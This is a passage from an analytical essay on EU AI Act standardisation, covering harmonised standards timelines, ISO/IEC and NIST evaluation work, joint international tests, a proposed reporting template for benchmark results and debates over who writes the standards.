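The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission announced its citation on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* (2026) reports. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption of conformity covers only Article 17, the quality management duty for providers of high-risk systems. The standard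 does not help to rank language models by capability.

This one citation came 41 months after the request. At its recent rate, the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by about 48 points in that time, more than the gap between the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra.

The Commission had still not issued a standardisation request for general-purpose models in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. This is hard to reconcile with its duty to issue requests "without undue delay", as quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. The Commission can reply that the same paragraph requires requests for Chapter V only "as applicable".

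Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission was deliberately delaying standards to try out the Code of Practice first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. That date is plausible because if the Commission made a request in January 2027 and the work took another 41 months, the first citation would come in June 2030.

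According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), the Commission's draft Standardisation Regulation of 6 October 2026 would cut the average time for developing a standard from about six years to four. It would also allow more use of alternative specifications. Parliament and the Council still have to consider the draft. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating their benchmarks every six months, which would mean eight updates even in the shorter four-year period.

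### International work on testing

More relevant work is under way outside the EU's formal process, at the international bodies ISO and IEC. They publish a common vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, and a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. The overview of testing in that series adapts established software-testing practice to AI systems, from planning a test to documenting it. The overview helps an organisation test methodically, but two organisations could follow it and still choose different benchmarks, token limits and scoring rules.

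Guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, is more relevant to Article 51. In January 2026, it published draft practices for choosing a suitable benchmark for automated evaluations of language models, designing and running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. A separate NIST report from February distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions it represents. Classification depends on the latter, because the law concerns a model's capabilities rather than its performance on 198 particular questions.

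The NIST practices are voluntary and cover only automated benchmarks. Expert red-teaming and studies with human users need other methods. NIST also had no reason to say how capable a model must be to count as one of the most advanced under EU law.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) runs joint tests. Its members include the EU, the UK, the US, Japan and Singapore (Christoph, 2026, *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*). In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B. Later exercises covered several languages and then agents. Joint tests can reveal differences that a written protocol misses, such as how two laboratories handle the same unfinished answer. The UK is coordinating the network in 2026 and has promised best-practice documentation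 this year.

| Work | What it specifies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 standards | Duties for high-risk AI systems | Evaluation of general-purpose models |
| ISO/IEC vocabulary and testing series | Terms, test planning and documentation | Particular benchmarks, model settings, pass marks |
| NIST drafts and reports | Benchmark selection, protocol design, statistics and reporting | A legal threshold; methods other than automated benchmarks |
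| NAAIMES joint tests | Shared protocols for individual exercises | Binding rules, a permanent set of tests, pass marks |

### What can be standardised now

People who disagree about what a score means can often agree on how to report it. Someone who doubts that GPQA Diamond measures scientific reasoning can still accept that a report of a GPQA Diamond score should include the token limit. Standards bodies could therefore agree on reporting rules without waiting for a better theory of intelligence.

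A technical standard could set rules for the prompt, tools, temperature, token limit, number of runs and scoring method, and require testers to state the exact version of the model and the test. To measure uncertainty, it could require the Wilson interval for small tests and a question-by-question comparison when testers run two models on the same test. To make results reproducible, it could require testers to keep every answer and give the regulator secure access.

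A standard could also include a comparison with random guessing and a limit on the share of missing answers. These simple checks would have caught DeepSeek-R1's failed run in the JRC trial.

It is too early to standardise which abilities matter. The six-test basket gives programming a large role, while the four domains that Burden and colleagues selected leave out knowledge. Neither choice follows from the Act. A standard could require testers to explain what a benchmark measures and give evidence that it does so, but a fixed list of abilities would turn one group's current opinion into a rule for years.

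Pass marks are also unsuitable for technical standards, though they would be easy to specify. Better measurement would show more accurately how many models each possible pass mark would cover, but not which one is right. That depends on how much risk and regulatory cost the EU is willing to accept, so the Commission should decide.

Sufficient elicitation is harder to standardize because a standard can't yet define how much effort is enough. For now, it can require evidence of effort. For example, it could require testers to run the model with several computing budgets and report whether its score was still rising. GPT-6 Astra's score with ARC Prize's Standard harness was still rising at the highest reasoning setting. But a score that had stopped rising wouldn't prove that the testers had done enough, because different software might still raise it, as the Provider Adapter did for Astra.

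### A minimal reporting template

Christoph proposes that the AI Office require a standardised summary of each systemic-risk evaluation. The summary would list the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation and statistical methods, the hazards covered and the known limitations. A summary for classification would need to list the ability tested instead of the hazards, and also the reference model.

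The following template has 12 fields, filled in for the GPQA Diamond result that Guo and colleagues published for DeepSeek-R1:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ability and purpose | Graduate-level science questions, for comparison with other models |
| Model and access | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 version; full access |
| Test | GPQA Diamond, 198 public questions with four options each |
| Prompt | No worked examples |
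| Sampling | Temperature 0.6, up to 32,768 tokens per response, average of 64 runs |
| Tools | No web access |
| Scoring | Share of correct answers; share of unfinished responses not given |
| Result and uncertainty | 71.5%; no interval given |
| Contamination | Developer removed training texts with ten-word overlaps; paraphrases may remain |
| Comparison | DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.1%; OpenAI's o1 scored 75.7% in OpenAI's own report |
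| Evaluator | The model's developer |
| Records | Public model weights; no answers to individual questions in the paper |

With 198 questions, the simple formula gives an interval from about 65% to 78% for DeepSeek-R1's score. The true interval is probably somewhat narrower, because averaging 64 runs removes part of the noise, but calculating it would require the answers to individual questions. The score for OpenAI's o1, which comes from a different laboratory, falls inside the interval. If o1 were the reference model, this result alone couldn't establish whether DeepSeek-R1 matched it.

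The template would also have helped explain the same model's failed run in the JRC trial. A regulator with two completed forms would have known to look at the token limit and the share of unfinished responses.

The form would help readers notice that two results were produced under different conditions, but it wouldn't make the results comparable. For example, ARC Prize documented both of its harnesses for Astra, yet scores from one still can't be compared with scores from the other.

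Such a form would take little time to complete, since a competent tester already has the information. The provider could send sensitive entries to the AI Office in confidence. The main risk is that officials might treat a complete form as proof of a good test. Someone with technical knowledge has to read the answers, because a provider could fill in all 12 fields accurately and still have chosen an unsuitable benchmark.

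### When to standardise

Supporters of early standards want certainty and comparable results. The European Commission describes standards as "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty". Christoph adds that companies will have to prepare several versions of the same evidence if each country designs its own reporting form. If the EU used a common format, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could decide whether an evaluation met its own requirements without repeating it. RAND researchers have called this "portability", and Christoph supports their proposal for an EU task force on evaluation standards.

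The argument for flexible guidance is that tests become outdated within months, while standards take years to develop. A cited standard could also protect outdated methods. If a standard cited in 2030 contained a set of hacking exercises that every leading model could solve by 2031, a provider that ran only those exercises would still benefit from the presumption of conformity until the Commission withdrew or restricted the citation. The Code avoids this problem by requiring state-of-the-art evaluations without listing a fixed set of tests.

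Waiting for standards has its own drawbacks when legal duties depend on them. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the legislators chose fixed dates rather than tying them to the publication of standards. The duties for general-purpose models took effect without any standards, so the AI Office at least gets evidence from real evaluations before it requests a standard.

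A third approach would do measurement research before setting standards. Bean and colleagues found that many benchmarks come without any evidence that they are valid. A standard based on such tests would make results consistent but not meaningful. Researchers would need to establish which tests predict performance on new tasks, how much elicitation changes a model's rank, and whether ability scales such as ADeLe work for the newest models.

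This objection is convincing for abilities and pass marks but weak for reporting. Benchmark research depends on knowing how testers obtained their scores, and missing settings make past results hard to reuse. The Commission should therefore request a short standard on reporting and statistics now and leave the choice of tests to guidance that it can revise every six months. The request would also make common specifications possible if the standards bodies missed the deadline. The AI Office could publish the form as guidance within weeks, without waiting for the standard.

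### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open up the minutes and working documents. The group argued that these demands have a legal basis because the Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law.

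The European Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It also defended industry's role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It added that AI providers couldn't take part at all if the Commission's conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups applied to JTC 21.

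The headcount is weak evidence of balance. It comes from a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, and the Commission concedes that it has no official statistics and that the membership list doesn't give professional affiliations. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. A large company can pay several engineers to attend every meeting for years, while a charity's only expert may have to choose between working groups. The Commission gives a total of about €4.2 million a year, for standards of every kind, to the four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers.

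Still, the committee also includes interests other than industry. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade union confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry. The acceleration measures of October 2025 weaken these safeguards somewhat, because a small group finishes the delayed drafts and comments may not be addressed until the next version.

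The Ombudsman was only partly satisfied with the Commission's reply. In an April 2026 letter, published with the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she wrote that important issues remained, including public access to agendas, minutes and the list of participants. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that she was still pressing for more openness on 27 November.

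The problem could be worse for general-purpose models, because the companies with the most testing experience also make the models that the tests would classify. An expert from such a company might favour a benchmark on which its model scored just below the threshold, and outsiders might not have the data to notice. The same expert would gain much less from a rule requiring everyone to report token limits and missing answers. This is another reason to let the standards bodies set the technical reporting rules and the Commission set the threshold, since Parliament and the Council can block the Commission's delegated acts.
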